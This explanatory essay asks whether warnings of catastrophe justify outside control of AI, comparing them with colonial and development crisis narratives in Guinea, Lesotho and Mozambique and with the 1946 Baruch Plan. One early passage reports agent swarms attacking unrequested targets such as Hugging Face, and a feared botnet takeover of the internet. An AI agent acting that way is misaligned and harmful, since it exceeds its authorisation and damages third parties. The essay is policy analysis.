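# Warnings of catastrophe as a justification for outside control of AI

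## What does it mean to say that a warning of catastrophe justifies outside control?

According to *Webs of power*, by the anthropologists Fairhead and Leach, Guinea made setting bush fires punishable by death in the 1970s, when its officials believed that villagers' fires were turning forest into savanna. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI systems could soon do catastrophic damage, and proposed that outside evaluators, governments and the companies together hold back the pace of development.

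The two cases have little in common except the structure of the reasoning. In both, the argument is that a disaster is coming, that the people who now hold the land or the technology will not prevent it, and that someone else should therefore have authority over it. Outside control means that people other than those who now own, build or use a resource or technology have power over it. A forester who fines a farmer for burning her own fallow exercises outside control, and so does a regulator who forbids a company to release an AI model.

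A risk narrative is a story about what disaster is coming, why, and what people must do to stop it. Calling it a narrative does not imply that it is false. Development researchers use the term "crisis narratives" for such stories about land, food, forests or population. Fairhead and Leach describe them as ready-made accounts that serve officials with poor data and little time, and that "fill confidently the gap between ignorance and expediency".

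Stories about AI also tend to come with a proposed remedy. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects AI more capable than humans to wipe humanity out, wants an international halt or strict regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen foresees abundance and wants regulators not to interfere. The Distributed AI Research Institute, concerned with harm to marginalised people now, wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. The comparison shows how closely a picture of the future can be tied to a view about who should be in charge, though one text per camp is too little to establish what the members of each camp think.

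Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a whole society or larger. Existential risk is the subset in which the harm would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Amodei's most concrete fear is that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it. Public statements often put the two kinds of harm side by side. In a 2023 statement quoted in Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, the Center for AI Safety ranked extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". A reader can find the botnet plausible without accepting any claim about extinction, and a measure proportionate to extinction may be far too strong for a botnet.

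### Who would control whom

"Control of AI" covers at least three relations, and Amodei's proposals touch all of them.

Outside control can mean that states control developers. Amodei wants governments to require every frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models of its time) to give evaluators the same access as employees. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went on to outline legislation that includes limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves.

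Leading companies may control their rivals and their users. The September essay also calls on frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In practice, such an agreement would also set the terms for firms that arrive later. A developer's safeguards already determine what its customers can do with a model. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but he questions whether the industry should police itself, and he observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

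Outside control may mean that powerful countries control other countries. Amodei has backed restrictions on the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted by the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, saw the September essay as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology".

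Each relation needs its own defence. A person can consistently want a government to inspect AI companies, deny that those companies should limit how fast their competitors develop AI, and have no view on whether China should be able to buy chips. People use the same evidence of danger to support all three proposals, so it is easy to move from accepting one to accepting the others without noticing.

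### Four premises

An argument that runs from a warning to outside control needs four premises:

1. The danger is real, in the sense of being likely enough to act on.
2. It is urgent.
3. The present holders are unfit to deal with it.
4. The proposed controller is fit to deal with it.

This list comes from no published theory. It is a device for taking such arguments apart, and another division might serve as well.

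Amodei's essay addresses each of these points. He illustrates the danger with an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He sees urgency in AI's growing part in building its own successors. He doubts that companies will restrain themselves individually, because commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom". He cites banking, where supervisors sometimes work among a bank's own employees, as evidence that embedded evaluators could do the job.

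Urgency deserves some suspicion because it is a reason both to act and to cut short the discussion of who should act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen and Lorimer, 2025) examined the public pronouncements of influential technology commentators and concluded that their assumptions about time leave less room for democratic intervention. In the September essay, however, Amodei argues that a slower pace would give the public more time to deliberate. Whether urgency limits democratic choice therefore depends on what the speaker wants done quickly.

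Whether a warning of catastrophe justifies outside control depends heavily on the controller's fitness. In an invented case, a village draws its water from a reservoir behind an old earth dam. An engineer finds a crack and reports that the dam will probably fail in the next rainy season. She is right, and the village has put off repairs for ten years. A bottling company offers to take over the dam, along with the right to decide who draws water. The urgent danger and the village's neglect don't establish that the company employs anyone who can mend a dam, that it would do the job better than the district water office, or that three months of repairs would justify giving it permanent control of the water.

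The gap is easy to see in symbols. Let *p* be the probability of disaster under the best available alternative, *q* the probability once the new controller is in charge, *L* the loss if disaster strikes, and *C* the cost of the control itself, including the cost of its abuse. On a plain count of expected losses, the transfer is worth making only if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

The engineer's report helps us estimate *p* and *L*, but not *q* or *C*, which depend on the company. If the company cannot mend dams, *q* is no lower than *p*, so the left side is zero or negative no matter how bad the flood would be.

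The formula also explains why existential warnings in particular are persuasive. When *L* is the loss of humanity's whole future, even a tiny reduction in its probability seems to outweigh almost any drawback of control. This reasoning supports control only if control does reduce the probability. If the controller makes disaster more likely, *q* is greater than *p*, and the size of *L* becomes an equally strong reason against the transfer.

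### How a warning wins authority

In political science, securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security* (1998), and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarizes its parts. A speaker, usually someone whose position lends weight to the claim, declares that something is in mortal danger. This "referent object" may be a state, an economy, a people or the climate. If the audience, which may be the public or a circle of officials, accepts the claim, the speaker can win approval for an exceptional measure, such as special powers or the suspension of ordinary rights. Until the audience accepts it, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move".

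The threats used to justify outside control are not always the ones that kill the most people. Critical Legal Thinking notes that traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks do, but governments used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights after 2001.

Several scholars have applied the theory to AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, used it to analyse twenty-five speech acts in the United States. The September 2026 warning partly fits the theory. The speaker was the head of a leading company, the thing in danger was society at large, and the proposed measure was a limit on the pace of AI. The audience is harder to identify. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", although Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders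 Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown. The warning thus had some success with the industry but met an initial refusal from the White House, and the theory gives little help in deciding which of them is the relevant audience. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* counts the audience among the theory's least developed concepts.

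In *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, Floyd (2016) proposes a definition of securitization that gives no role to the audience, whose consent the 1998 test requires. On her definition, securitization succeeds when a speaker identifies a threat, the speaker or someone following the speaker's instructions then changes behaviour, and the speaker cites the threat to justify the change. By that test, Amodei's warning succeeded once Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, as he reports it has.

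It is also unclear what counts as an exceptional measure. Floyd quotes the 1998 book as describing securitization in terms of "breaking free of rules", but finds the book inconsistent on whether any rules must actually be broken. A law requiring companies to admit inspectors breaks no rules if a parliament debates and passes it in the usual way. Such a law looks closer to what some scholars call riskification, which means permanent programmes that make a society less vulnerable, in place of emergency action against an enemy. Floyd discusses riskification but rejects it as a separate category. The agreement among companies to slow down is a better candidate for an exceptional measure. Amodei concedes that some forms of it are "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

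People who accept a warning about AI may still have a different danger in mind from the speaker's. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured how closely words were associated within fifteen-word spans of 2023–2025 policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China. A score of 0 means two words appear together no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together. The word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the European texts (0.517) and "robustness" in the American ones (0.383). In the Chinese texts, where one word covers both safety and security, it was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under one vocabulary. Word counts from official texts are weak evidence of what officials do, so they don't support a conclusion this strong. Still,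 the result is a reason not to assume that people who are alarmed about AI agree on what to control, let alone on who should control it.

Securitization theory describes how a claim gains acceptance, which does not show that the claim is true, since audiences have believed false alarms and ignored sound ones. Someone can also accept the theory and still think that alarm is sometimes right. According to Critical Legal Thinking, some of the theory's critics argue that the climate crisis is so dire that governments should treat it as a matter of survival.

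### Truth, sincerity and benefit

Disputes about AI warnings often confuse whether the warning is true, whether its author believes it, and who gains from it. Amodei mentions that Anthropic's advocacy has drawn accusations of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Accusing someone of hype means saying that they exaggerate the danger, perhaps knowingly. Calling someone a "doomer" implies that they are sincere but mistaken. Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the industry they should restrain. That charge concerns who benefits, so it can be true even if the danger is real and the speaker is honest.

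Published criticism divides along the same lines. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, questions whether the warnings are true. He examines the chain of claims that AI will rapidly improve itself (an intelligence explosion), become superintelligent, and then pursue goals that are fatal to humans (lethal misalignment). He finished in November 2025, before the incidents that Amodei relies on, so his case needs testing against newer evidence. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, writes about how the warnings benefit the industry. He argues that where cigarette companies responded to the threat of regulation in the 1950s by calling for more research, the AI industry floods the debate with possible future risks. On sincerity, Alberto mentions a suspicion that the September essay was a "marketing ploy" ahead of Anthropic's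 share offering, but sets it aside and takes Amodei at his word. Karpf is willing to grant for the sake of argument that the concern is genuine, but his objection still applies because it is about who should hold the authority.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose the bottling company had paid the engineer to report a crack, and she wrote her report without inspecting the dam. She would be insincere and she would profit, but the dam might still be cracked. In Guinea, by contrast, the forestry service got part of its income from fines and permits, and according to Fairhead and Leach, its staff sincerely believed that forest was being lost when it was not.

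The questions of whether a warning is true and who benefits from it also bear on different premises. The first concerns whether the danger is real and how soon it will come. The second bears most directly on whether the controller is fit for the role, since anyone who profits from holding authority has a reason to keep it after the danger has passed.

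## How have stories of crisis shifted control in poor countries?

Governments and aid agencies in Africa have often taken charge of land on the grounds that its farmers were ruining it. Field evidence has frequently contradicted these stories, but they have persisted, and the policy analyst Emery Roe tried to explain why. Since the stories had lasted so well, Roe (1991), in *Development narratives, or making the best of blueprint development*, thought it wiser to ask how people could improve or replace them than to dismiss them as myths or fads, as critics tended to do.

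Roe's explanation starts with how little officials know when they have to act. An official setting the rules for a district's pasture rarely knows how much grass grew there thirty years ago, what the herders will do next or when the rains will come. She can use a story with a beginning, middle and end to decide which facts matter and what to do about them. The Cynefin Co's *Picking up the thread* (2008) quotes a passage from Roe's 1994 book, *Narrative Policy Analysis*, in which he credits development narratives with "establishing and fixing the assumptions for decision making", so that governments and donors can act under extreme uncertainty.

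A well-known example is the "tragedy of the commons", in which herders share a pasture. Each gains by adding an animal while everyone bears the damage, so together they graze the land bare unless a private owner or the state takes it over. A course paper published by MIT OpenCourseWare objects that changes in rainfall and competing uses of land, rather than the form of ownership, turn rangeland into desert. According to its summary of Roe's account, project designers kept the story because it gave them a working model without a detailed study of each site, and because nobody had an equally "straightforward narrative that tells a better story".

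On this view, a critic who proves the story wrong about one district leaves the official with the same decision to make and less to base it on. A failed project can even make a simple story more appealing, because failure adds uncertainty. Simplification is not always harmful, however. *Paradigms and Politics* (Hoben, 1995) cites the economist Albert Hirschman's finding that the development programmes that succeeded in raising money and organising people also rested on naive and optimistic assumptions.

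Roe's later *Except-Africa* (1995) rejects as factually wrong two stories he found among development elites. One was that development works everywhere except in Africa, and the other was a doomsday scenario in which Africa's growing population outruns its resources. In a passage that Schuetze (2015) quotes at length in *Narrative Fortresses*, Roe argues that development experts and their institutions use crisis narratives to "claim rights to stewardship over land and resources they do not own".

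Roe calls crisis narratives the "primary means" of claiming stewardship. Testing that would require comparing them with other means, such as loan conditions and ordinary legislation. His two papers are also in some tension. If the stories last because they steady decisions, it is odd that the two he attacked in 1995 did this, in his judgement, extremely poorly. The claim to stewardship may explain why they lasted, since a story can mislead an official and still justify her department's existence.

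Crisis narratives about land also make it easy to skip a step in the argument for outside control. If farmers' fires are destroying the forest, the fires are both the danger and the proof that farmers are unfit to manage it, and the speed of the loss makes the matter urgent. That supplies three of the four premises, and people can then accept the fourth, that the forester who takes over is fit to manage the forest, without discussing it.

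### The forest islands of Kissidougou

Kissidougou is a prefecture in Guinea, on the border between West Africa's rainforest and its savanna. Most of its roughly 800 villages stand in patches of dense forest surrounded by more open country. To a newcomer, the patches look like remnants of a larger forest. Captain Valentin, one of the first French officers to occupy the area, reported in 1893 that an immense forest had covered the land until fairly recently. In *Reading Forest History Backwards*, Fairhead and Leach (1995) trace this belief through a hundred years of policy.

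Botanists gave scientific form to the belief that forest was retreating. Maps of West African vegetation show bands running from desert in the north to rainforest in the south, and these are easily mistaken for stages in time, with forest decaying into savanna and savanna into desert. Botanists took the tree species at the edges of forest patches as a sign of retreat, and later observers took oil palms as survivors of the lost forest. Two of the botanists, Aubréville and Adam, rose to senior posts in the colonial forestry administration, where inferring history from a single look at the landscape became the standard method. This reasoning continued after independence, and in 1993 an aid project took forty Kissidougou farmers to northern Mali to show them what it believed their own land would become.

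Forecasters repeatedly warned that disaster was near. In the drought of 1914, the head of the local agricultural station, who had been there for six months, predicted "a complete desert" with nothing left but bare granite. In the 1940s, foresters expected the forest patches to last only a few decades. Guinea's 1988 forestry policy again predicted that the region would soon become poor savanna. As the predicted disaster failed to arrive, accounts gave increasingly recent dates for the lost forest. A 1986 report claimed that dense forest had reached thirty kilometres north of Kissidougou town in 1945, but Adam, writing at about that time, had found forest and savanna distributed much as they are now.

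Fairhead and Leach checked the belief against air photographs from 1952, 1982 and 1991, satellite data from 1989 to 1992, and descriptions of the landscape in archives going back to 1893. They also did fieldwork in the villages during 1992 and 1993 and recorded more than 200 hours of old people's accounts of how they had used the land.

The photographs showed more trees in the later years. Forest patches had formed and grown around recently founded villages, the savannas of the north and east had become more wooded, and young forest had completely replaced grassland in parts of the south and south-east. The archives included a description by the first Frenchman to enter Kissi country, in 1892 or 1893, of burning grasslands dotted with clumps of forest that had villages in the middle.

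Oral history is harder to use, because families try to prove that they arrived first by telling stories about the empty land their ancestors found. Fairhead and Leach therefore gave weight to memories of everyday things, such as what people used for firewood and roofing. In the south, farmers began having to fell trees to clear their fields, which is unnecessary in grassland. The edible fungi and the termites they grow with had also changed. Accounts collected separately agreed with one another and with the photographs.

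Villagers could also explain how the patches came about. They cut the grass around their houses for thatch and fencing, which leaves little for the dry-season fires to burn. Cattle tethered at the edge of the village eat more of the grass and manure the ground, and trees then seed themselves. During the wars of the nineteenth century, villagers planted rings of fast-growing silk-cotton trees as fortifications, and other forest trees came up in their shade. Years of gardening loosened the soil in the surrounding savanna, so trees took root there once the farmers moved on. The climate also helped, as the region had been getting wetter since about 1850.

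The evidence is strongest for the forty years that the photographs cover, which policy-makers believed were the worst. For earlier periods it rests on documents and memory. The evidence contradicts the story of a great forest in rapid retreat, though it does not show that villagers planted every forest in Kissidougou.

Meanwhile, the false reading had shifted a good deal of control. The colonial government created the first two forest reserves in 1932, as part of a "curtain" against the advancing savanna, and people still resented the loss sixty years later. By the 1950s a farmer needed a permit to cut even a single tree of a protected species, and permit sales had become one of the forestry service's main sources of revenue. Villagers who could not get permits offered guards hospitality so that the guards would ignore the cutting. A total ban on setting bush fires in September 1972 carried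 the death penalty, though Fairhead and Leach mention no executions under it. They do describe forest agents who used the law to extort villagers, often for their own gain, at a time when official pay was falling.

The service grew along with its powers. Kissidougou had one forest guard in 1940 and 75 forest agents in 1984. Across Guinea, forestry staff increased from 138 in 1958 to 3,194 in 1986.

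Some of what the foresters justified by saying the forest was vanishing harmed the forest or the people in it. After the Second World War, the forest service reasoned that since the forest patches were doomed, loggers might as well take the valuable timber, and by 1956 Kissidougou was Guinea's leading timber producer. Villagers later received only a trivial royalty when outsiders felled trees in their forest. In the drier north, farmers had always lit small fires early in the dry season to protect houses and crops from fiercer fires later. When the guards stopped them doing this openly, damage to plantations increased, while the annual fires seem to have burned as widely as before. The fire rules probably did some good in the south-east, where they reinforced the villagers' existing practice of cutting firebreaks.

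Foreign aid added another reason to see degradation. A comparison of satellite images of eastern Guinea taken ten years apart seemed to show severe loss of vegetation, and a regional programme won major funding on that basis. Yet the environmental services saw no need to compare their own recent images with those of 1952. At a conference in 1993, the prefecture's second-ranking administrator said openly that "Donors are interested principally in environmental projects" and that Kissidougou should seek their money. Officials regarded the new findings as subversive because they threatened budgets and jobs. Villagers told visiting experts what the experts expected to hear, partly from fear and politeness and partly in the hope of getting a school or a road.

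This system could work without anyone lying. Officials who believed the forest was vanishing could attract funds, while those who doubted it had no crisis to raise funds for, so few people with authority had a reason to find out that the belief was false.

### A failed project in Lesotho

James Ferguson's *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990) is about what a development project accomplishes when it fails. The Thaba-Tseka project, funded mainly by the World Bank and Canada, ran from 1975 to 1984 in the mountains of Lesotho, a small country surrounded by South Africa. Its planners saw Lesotho as a nation of traditional farmers with little connection to the modern economy, so they thought its people needed roads, better livestock and advice on grazing.

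Ferguson thought this picture was nearly the opposite of the truth. Lesotho's farmers had exported grain to their neighbours in the nineteenth century, before white settlers took much of their best land. By the 1970s, rural families depended heavily on the wages of men who worked in South African mines. They were poor because of lost land, low pay and a political order that kept them from settling where the jobs were. An aid agency could not change those things by improving mountain pasture, but it could supply roads and bulls, which were exactly what the planners said Lesotho lacked. Ferguson's general point, as Olwig summarises it in *A Bit Too Simple*, is that the development sector tends to frame problems as needing the apolitical, technical help that it claims to be able to give.

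The planners misread the role of livestock. They wanted owners to keep fewer and better animals and sell the rest, and they fenced off land for a grazing association. But a miner's cattle were his savings for old age. Relatives could easily claim cash, while by custom people sold cattle only in serious need. Owners therefore had good reason to keep animals that looked worthless to an expert in beef production. Local people cut the fences, and the scheme collapsed.

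The project did leave behind a road to the capital and a new district centre with a police station and other government offices. These gave the state a much stronger presence in a region where it had been weak. Ferguson did not think anyone had designed the project for this purpose. He argued that the technical language of development kept the growth of state power from looking like a political matter, so hardly anyone debated it as one.

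Historians have questioned how far politics disappeared. John Aerni-Flessner's *Development, Politics, and the Centralization of State Power in Lesotho, 1960–75* (2014) finds that, in the years before the project, politicians competed for development money and the government used it to strengthen its own position. If that was already the practice, the police station at Thaba-Tseka looks less like an accident, and Lesotho's own leaders played a larger part in events than a study focused on foreign planners would suggest. This affects Ferguson's account of intentions more than his account of results.

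The lesson of Thaba-Tseka for choosing a controller is that the people who define a problem can define it so that they are the ones qualified to solve it. Nobody forecast a catastrophe there, so the case provides little evidence about whether officials should believe alarming predictions.

### Three to five years on Mount Gorongosa

In Mozambique, the forecast included a deadline. The American entrepreneur Greg Carr had begun to restore Gorongosa National Park, which had lost most of its wildlife during the civil war. In September 2005, he and an ecologist flew by helicopter over Mount Gorongosa, more than twenty kilometres outside the park, and were alarmed by fires and bare patches on its slopes. September is the end of the dry season, when farmers there burn their fields and clear firebreaks around their homes.

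Within four months Carr's foundation had a report, based on six helicopter transects, satellite images and a nine-day visit on the ground. The foundation's scientists concluded that in "no more than three to five years" the damage to the ecosystem would probably be beyond repair. They listed the loss of the mountain's tourism potential among the threats to it. The foundation also paid for a video called *Save the Mountain*.

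Schuetze, an anthropologist who had lived on the mountain, found the campaign so convincing that she expected to see bare hillsides when she returned in 2006. But the edge of the rainforest above her hosts' fields was where it had been two years before, and it had hardly moved by 2008. In 2009 the park's website postponed the predicted collapse to 2011, and later it gave no date at all. The conclusion that the mountain needed outside management did not change.

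The residents had their own crisis narrative, in which the park was the danger. The Portuguese had expelled people to create it, and later gave a German dairy farmer a large piece of the mountain. During the civil war, government troops had burned homes and granaries to drive families into the lowlands. So when the foundation held a meeting in January 2006 to propose a "partnership" to manage the mountaintop, everyone who spoke refused. The official report of the meeting recommended finding other ways to present the idea, and added that a "weak capacity to understand complex issues" was common in such communities. A month later the organisers made the same proposal, and the audience walked out.

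From then on, each side's actions confirmed what the other already believed. In 2007 the foundation hired dozens of rangers, who fined farmers for cutting certain trees and pressed them to plant seedlings in their fields. One man told the rangers that residents would pull up the seedlings as soon as the rangers left. Park staff flew over the mountain in helicopters, which reminded people of the air attacks of the war. Because the residents would not agree, the project's leaders turned to the national government, which announced in 2010 that everything above 700 metres now belonged to the park. Schuetze read the news online in the United States, months before anyone held a meeting on the mountain to announce it.

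When Schuetze went back in mid-2011, she found large fields near the summit where solid forest had stood in 2008. Until then people had kept out of the area because the spirits of the land's first rulers lived there. Some residents told her that the farmers wanted to earn what they could from potatoes before the park evicted them. Others thought the farmers were hoping outsiders would lose interest once the trees were gone, or were taking revenge. "It's almost a competition," one man said. The provincial governor, a district official and some rangers had been telling people to get ready to move. When Schuetze told the park's managers this, they were dismayed and said no such plan existed.

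Schuetze calls the two positions "narrative fortresses" and argues that both sides' sense of urgency made compromise seem impossible. She does not try to decide which story was true. She acknowledges that she knew the residents much better than she knew the park's staff, and she judged the forest by eye from one side of the mountain. A satellite survey of the whole mountain might have given the scientists more support. The link between annexation and clearing depends on what residents told her, and potatoes would have been worth growing even without annexation.

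Even with those reservations, the case shows how a warning can increase the danger it describes. Outside control was supposed to make disaster less likely (*q* below *p*, in the earlier inequality), but the attempt to impose it appears to have made disaster more likely, at least near the summit. The foundation could have been right that the forest was fragile and still have chosen a method that put it at greater risk.

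### Objections to this literature

These cases come from a biased sample. If Fairhead and Leach had found a shrinking forest in Kissidougou, they would have written an ordinary study of deforestation, and nobody would now cite it as an example of a crisis narrative. Scholars seldom use the term for warnings that turned out to be correct, so the literature does not show how often such warnings are false. It does show that sincere, well-educated people with plenty of data can believe a false warning for a century, which is a reason to check warnings but not to assume they are wrong.

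A second objection is that the land is often degraded and the people are often in need. After the famine of 1985, Ethiopia began a huge land reclamation programme with foreign support, paying workers in food. Hoben reports that in five years peasants built more than a million kilometres of earth and stone banks and almost half a million kilometres of terraces, and planted 300,000 hectares of trees. He argues that much of this was wasted or did harm. The most rigorous research then available had found that terracing lowered harvests under most conditions, and farmers would not maintain the works without food payments or coercion. Yet he has no doubt that soil erosion was a serious problem in large parts of the highlands. He thinks the official story exaggerated its speed and misjudged its causes.

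The Ethiopian case is in some ways more instructive than the Guinean one, because the danger was partly real. The government and its donors were wrong, however, to claim that they knew how to deal with it. They applied standard packages regardless of local conditions and did not consult the farmers. The government's own land reform had made farmers less secure in their holdings, and so less willing to invest in them. Similarly, Lesotho's villagers were poor by any measure, but the planners misunderstood why. Kissidougou did have a real forest problem by the 1990s. Officials had worried for decades about farmers' fires, but the main threat to the large trees was now commercial logging, which the forestry service had once encouraged. Town-based loggers with machines were thinning them out.

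An accurate warning can also blame the wrong people. Olwig describes a school event on climate change that foreign volunteers organised in Bolgatanga, in northern Ghana, in 2010. The children carried placards telling people to plant trees, recycle and stop burning the bush. A Ghanaian friend watching the event told her that the climate would change if people did not pick up their plastic. Climate change is real, but litter in Bolgatanga was not causing it. Much of the litter was empty water sachets, which people bought because many of them had no running water.

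Olwig reports that some scholars criticize studies of development language for often relying on written texts alone, which show what planners wrote but little about what happened afterwards. The people a project is meant to help are rarely as passive as its documents suggest. Aid workers in northern Ghana set up women's groups because donors regard women as especially vulnerable to disasters, but everyone involved assumed that men would join the groups too. In Guinea, villagers who had publicly agreed to plant trees let the project's nurseries burn in the dry season. A law or a project plan is therefore weak evidence that control has shifted. Fairhead and Leach, and Schuetze, are less open to this criticism than most, because they lived among the people the policies affected and could see which rules those people obeyed.

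### Counter-narratives

Roe argued that officials hold on to a story because they need one, so facts alone will not persuade them to drop it. He recommended that critics offer a counter-narrative, a rival story that is as simple and usable as the first but supports a different policy. He allowed that improving the existing story might sometimes be enough.

Kissidougou partly tests Roe's remedy, because Fairhead and Leach offered a rival story as well as facts. In their version, villagers create forest, so where there are more villages there are more forest patches. A busy official could grasp that as quickly as the old account. According to Fairhead and Leach, the environment and development agencies working in Kissidougou were astonished by the analysis but had accepted it by 1993. But their other paper reports that when they showed forestry staff the photographs, the staff looked for reasons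 to call the comparison invalid, suggesting for example that the pictures came from unusual years. A forester could understand the new story and still see that, if it were accepted, he would have no one to fine. Roe's remedy therefore seems insufficient where an organisation's income depends on the old story, because someone also has to change how the organisation earns its money.

This remedy is also risky, because a story that wins by being simple and useful may be no truer than the one it replaces. Gorongosa's residents already had a powerful counter-narrative, and they were right that the park would take over the upper mountain. But in their account, everyone connected with the foundation was a land thief, and this left no more room for compromise than the foundation's forecast did. Their account also failed to replace that forecast among people with power over the mountain. The foundation's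 story reached American television and the Mozambican government, while the residents had only a visiting anthropologist to record theirs.

Schuetze and Olwig both prefer many locally grounded accounts to a single rival account. This would guard against replacing one error with another, and it would have suited Kissidougou, where early burning made sense in the dry north and firebreaks worked in the wetter south-east. It helps less when an official in the capital, who knows little about either place, has to write one fire regulation for the whole country before the dry season starts.

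## When earlier technologies were called catastrophic, who took control and were the warnings right?

James A. Lewis of CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* that AI is the latest in a series of panics, all of which proved wrong. His examples include the age of famine that the *New Republic* announced in 1964 and a 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people. He says Covid-19 killed seven million over three years, but that is roughly the number of deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated about fifteen million deaths from the pandemic in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the forecast was more accurate than Lewis suggests.

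Lewis's list has the same weakness as the studies of Kissidougou and Gorongosa, because he chose warnings he believed had proved wrong. He leaves out the warnings about the ozone layer, which were correct. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he considers the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe.

### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to a United Nations commission. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) told the delegates that they had to choose "World Peace or World Destruction". He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous enough to threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, and it alone could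 do research on atomic explosives. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no great power could veto the punishment in the Security Council. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

Baruch addressed both the danger and whether the Authority was fit to control it. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could build a bomb within twelve months, which left no time for long debates about punishment. On competence, he argued that the Authority had to lead the world in atomic research, because inspectors who know less than the people they inspect will miss things. He said less about why every country should trust the Authority to be impartial.

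The plan grew out of a report that consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had written for the State Department. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added the penalties and removed the veto. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes other changes he made that suited American interests. Baruch shifted mining and refining to private industry and wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, before the United States had revealed anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Americans would give up little early on and could abandon the process partway through.

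Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that almost all of the moderate American press was favourable, while delegates privately complained that the veto clause was "unrealistic".

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and then consider how to make sure everyone complied. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so Gromyko's plan required it to disarm before it could check on the Soviet Union, whereas Baruch wanted inspections to come first.

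The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. His complaint was self-serving, since Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. A Soviet diplomat also told one of Baruch's aides privately that his government wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". But the complaint was partly justified, because during the early stages the United States would have kept its bombs while everyone else had to stop trying to build one.

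At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The commission dissolved in 1952, and a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan* recounts this history to look for lessons about superintelligent AI.

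The earlier inequality, (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*, uses a single number, *C*, for the burden of control, but in 1946 that burden differed between governments. Two governments could agree that the Authority would make nuclear war less likely and still disagree about whether to create it, because the country without a bomb would bear more of the burden at the start. Zaidi and Dafoe think the negotiations had more than enough reasons to fail. Some American officials supported the negotiations partly because they hoped to blame the Soviet Union if the talks collapsed. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether an Authority that both sides wanted would have worked.

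While the diplomats argued, General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb project, gained power by deciding who could see its secrets. He persuaded President Truman that the American monopoly would last a long time. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had written in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules stifled the debate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. American military planners also lacked information. One plan from January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had about seven at the end of that year. When only a few officials may study a danger, they control everyone else's estimate of it, and in this case Groves made the danger look more distant than it was.

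The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 created a lasting division of nuclear authority. Gusterson (2006), in *A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?*, describes the treaty as a bargain. The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China promised to help other members acquire nuclear energy and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In return, the other members agreed not to build weapons and to accept inspections. Israel, India and Pakistan refused to sign, saying the treaty enshrined "nuclear apartheid", and North Korea later withdrew.

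In a 1999 article, the anthropologist Gusterson criticised the usual defence of this division. He argues that Western officials and commentators assume "we" can be trusted with nuclear weapons and "they" cannot. He calls this orientalism, after the literary scholar Edward Said's account of how Westerners imagined the East as impulsive and treacherous, and themselves as rational and honest.

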